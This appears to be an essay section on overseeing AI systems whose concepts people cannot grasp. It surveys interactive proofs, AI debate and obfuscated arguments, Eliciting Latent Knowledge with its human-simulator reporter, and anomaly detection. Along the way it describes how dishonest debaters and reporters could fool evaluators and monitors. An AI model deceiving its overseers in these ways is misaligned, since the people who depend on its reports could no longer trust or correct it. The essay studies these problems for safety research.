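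The classic example uses graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same if sliding the dots of one, with the lines still attached, can make it match the other. A ring of six dots and a pair of separate triangles both have six dots and six lines, but sliding the dots cannot turn one into the other. With thousands of dots, it can be very hard to tell whether two graphs are the same.

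In the 1980s the computer scientists Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for a powerful machine, the prover, to convince a person that two graphs differ. Each round has three steps:

1. The person secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The person shuffles its dots at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover names the graph that the person chose.

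If the graphs differ, the prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could equally well have come from either, so even an all-powerful prover can only guess and will be right half the time. A prover who falsely claims that the graphs differ therefore has a 1/2^20 chance of passing 20 rounds, or about one in a million.

Afterwards, the person knows that the graphs differ but not how. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish extrinsic reasons for believing an answer, such as the source's record of being right, from reasons that come from the content of an explanation. When an oracle gives answers without explanations, people have only extrinsic reasons to believe it, and interpretability researchers want the other kind. An interactive proof provides a far better extrinsic reason than a good record, because it works even if the prover is trying to cheat. But the person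 still can't say anything about a third graph without going back to the prover.

The method also requires a question with an exact definition. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that research on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems by weaker overseers, generally assumes there is some formal way to certify the right answer. Many questions about AI systems lack one. Whether removing feature 8112 changes the verdict on a particular program is an exact question, and anyone with the model can answer it by running the model. But whether feature 8112 ever helps the model mislead its users depends on what counts as misleading, which nobody has defined in a way that a machine could check.

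### Debate between AI systems

For questions that call for human judgement, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, narrowing their disagreement until a person can judge which one is right. For example, one system might argue that a million-line program is safe and the other that it has a flaw. If they divide the disputed code into ten equal parts each round and the second system picks the part with the flaw, they will reach a single line after six rounds. The judge has to understand only that line and the steps that led to it.

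This works only if the honest debater can find the flaw. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater may be able to build an argument containing an error that neither side can find. For example, each of 1,000 steps might seem 99.9 percent certain. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. The honest debater can say there is probably a mistake, but any step the judge examines will look fine.

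*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The estimator no longer has to find the exact mistake, but the prover's argument must be stable, meaning that its conclusion barely changes if the estimates are slightly off. The argument with 1,000 steps is not stable, because lowering each estimate from 100 to 99.9 percent lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100 to 37 percent. If the prover instead supports its claim with many overlapping tests of the software, doubt about any one test barely affects the conclusion.

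Under these rules, an honest prover with a stable argument can always win, and an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than its opponent. But some true claims may have no stable argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes this restriction and proposes a new protocol.

There is some evidence that debate helps human judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments that compared it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than with debate. In experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026)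 accounted for judges' prior beliefs, so that they got no credit for answers they already knew. It found that people corrected their views through debate, but weaker AI judges didn't, which is a reason not to replace the human judge with a weaker model.

A judge can also reach the right verdict but come away with a false impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a debater can influence how the judge interprets true evidence, and what the judge decides later, by choosing how to frame it.

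A debate about feature 8112 would have a more basic difficulty, because the judge couldn't tell by looking whether a program had the property behind it. The debaters would have to turn their disagreement into one about something the judge could observe, such as whether the program will reveal a password when two people log in at once. The judge could then find out who was right about the password but would still not understand 8112.

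### An interpreter that understands what people cannot

Instead of judging a debate, people could ask another AI system, an interpreter, to study feature 8112 and report on it. If the interpreter grasped the concept, its reports could contain predictions, warnings and advice about which programs to reject. Similarly, a patient who can't read an X-ray can still learn from a radiologist that a bone is broken. But the patient can ask a second radiologist, and with enough training could learn to read the X-ray, whereas no person could ever check the interpreter's reading of feature 8112.

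Researchers would therefore need another reason to trust the interpreter. Looking inside it would raise the original problem again, because people couldn't fully understand an interpreter that grasps a concept closed to them. A simpler interpreter that people understood completely would not grasp 8112. A third system could examine the second, but researchers would have the same problem with the third.

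Interpreters can still be useful, because people can check some of their work without understanding it. People can test an interpreter's predictions by intervening on the model, as they would with an AI teacher, or hide known flaws in the model and count how many the interpreter finds. These tests would show how reliable an interpreter is on questions whose answers people can verify, but it might do well on all of those questions and still be wrong, or dishonest, about the rest.

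### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, made this worry precise with a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, answers people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. A thief might place a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor may "know" about the screen, since it has to work out what the camera will show, but people watching the video will notice nothing.

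Developers can train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer, but two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor has computed about the diamond, while a *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers match whenever people can tell what happened, so developers can't use the training data to tell which one they have. When the thief uses the screen, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

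The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes the 197 proposals it received and a counterexample to each main type. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers differ between situations that look identical on camera, since only the direct translator can tell them apart. But a dishonest reporter could use the predictor's activations as random numbers to vary its answers. Another idea was to penalise sudden changes in a reporter's answers. If the thief puts up the screen a little faster each time, the camera eventually fails to catch it, and the human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe". But the predictor may store its information as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change with a huge effect on the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then also change suddenly.

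The thought experiment is more hopeful than the case of 8112 in one respect. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that people could eventually understand the facts the predictor represents, given enough time or help from AI, but not with the computing power available for training. The obstacle is therefore limited computing power, not cognitive closure. If the predictor used concepts that are closed to people, extra time wouldn't help, and the developers would depend on the reporter permanently.

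Later work has confirmed that good feedback isn't enough. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two results about training that rewards answers an evaluator believes to be true. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every optimal system will reproduce them. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, the training may still produce a system that imitates the evaluator. No method that depends only on behaviour can rule this out.

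The second theorem shows only that training might fail. It assumes that the training method doesn't favour any system over others that perform equally well, but real methods may. It also doesn't cover methods that use information from inside the network, which the Alignment Research Center had already suspected would be necessary. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables. They ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart in the system's picture of the world. Feature 8112 presents the reverse difficulty, because people lack the concept they would need to ask about it.

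Some evidence from inside networks is encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers usually recovered the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. But these probes could be trained on known correct answers, while in the vault nobody could label the cases in which a thief had fooled everyone.

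*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to work around the lack of labels. During training, developers tell the model how good the evaluator is, from poor to excellent. When they use the model, they ask it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. They hope it will extend the trend from the evaluators it has seen to one that makes no mistakes. Friedl and colleagues' theorem allows this but doesn't guarantee it.

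In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center introduced a different approach, which is to detect when a model reaches a familiar prediction for an unfamiliar reason. If the predictor normally expects to see the diamond because the diamond is there, an expectation that comes from a screen should involve a different computation. A detector could raise an alarm without anyone understanding either computation, so in principle this would also work for 8112. But it would also raise alarms about harmless novelties, and people might find it hard to tell which alarms to take seriously.

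### Do safety questions need only human concepts?

People want to know whether an AI system will harm anyone, deceive them or steal the diamond, and they can ask this in words they already understand. On this view, researchers don't need to grasp 8112, as long as they get an honest answer about whether a program will leak passwords. In a talk also titled *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano argued that extracting a model's knowledge would go much of the way towards making powerful AI safe to use, even if it worked only in the easiest cases, where people could be fairly sure what the model knew and easily put it into words.

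The reply is that a system may cause familiar harms in ways that people have no concepts for. The Alignment Research Center's list of difficult cases includes tampering that, as far as any person can see, has nothing in common with the kinds people can detect. A monitor that recognised every known trick would miss it. People would still understand the question "Was the diamond stolen?", but the evidence needed to answer it might be expressible only in concepts they don't have.

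Researchers could still discover that 8112 was dangerous, without understanding it, by recording what happened when it was active. The physician John Snow did something similar in 1854, when he traced a cholera outbreak in London to a water pump about 30 years before Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes the disease. Snow had no concept of the bacterium, but he could count deaths and see where the victims got their water. This is only a partial remedy, because Snow needed hundreds of deaths to find the pattern, and nobody would want to learn about an AI system's worst behaviour that way.

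Deception is harder to judge than harm because it depends not only on whether a belief is false, but also on how and why a system produces it. Suppose a model changes people's minds using only true statements, chosen using a concept nobody can grasp. People couldn't tell whether this was deception or ordinary persuasion, because they couldn't understand what the model was doing. Charlie Steiner raised a related concern in the online discussion of *ARC's first technical report*. Even whether something is "the same diamond" depends on where people draw the line, and a system under pressure to find exceptions may find cases where human concepts give no clear answer.

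So the argument from human concepts is right that people can ask their questions in terms they understand, but too optimistic about whether they can trust the answers. If people had a reporter they could trust to translate a system's knowledge into its consequences for them, they wouldn't need to learn most alien concepts. Without one, they have to judge the system partly by how it works, and each important concept they can't grasp makes that harder.

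Developers could still remove feature 8112. If the model then caught 94 percent of security flaws instead of 96, they might accept the loss, after checking that the model hadn't stored the same information elsewhere. If it caught only 60 percent, they would have to choose between a reviewer that works well and one whose decisions people can understand.
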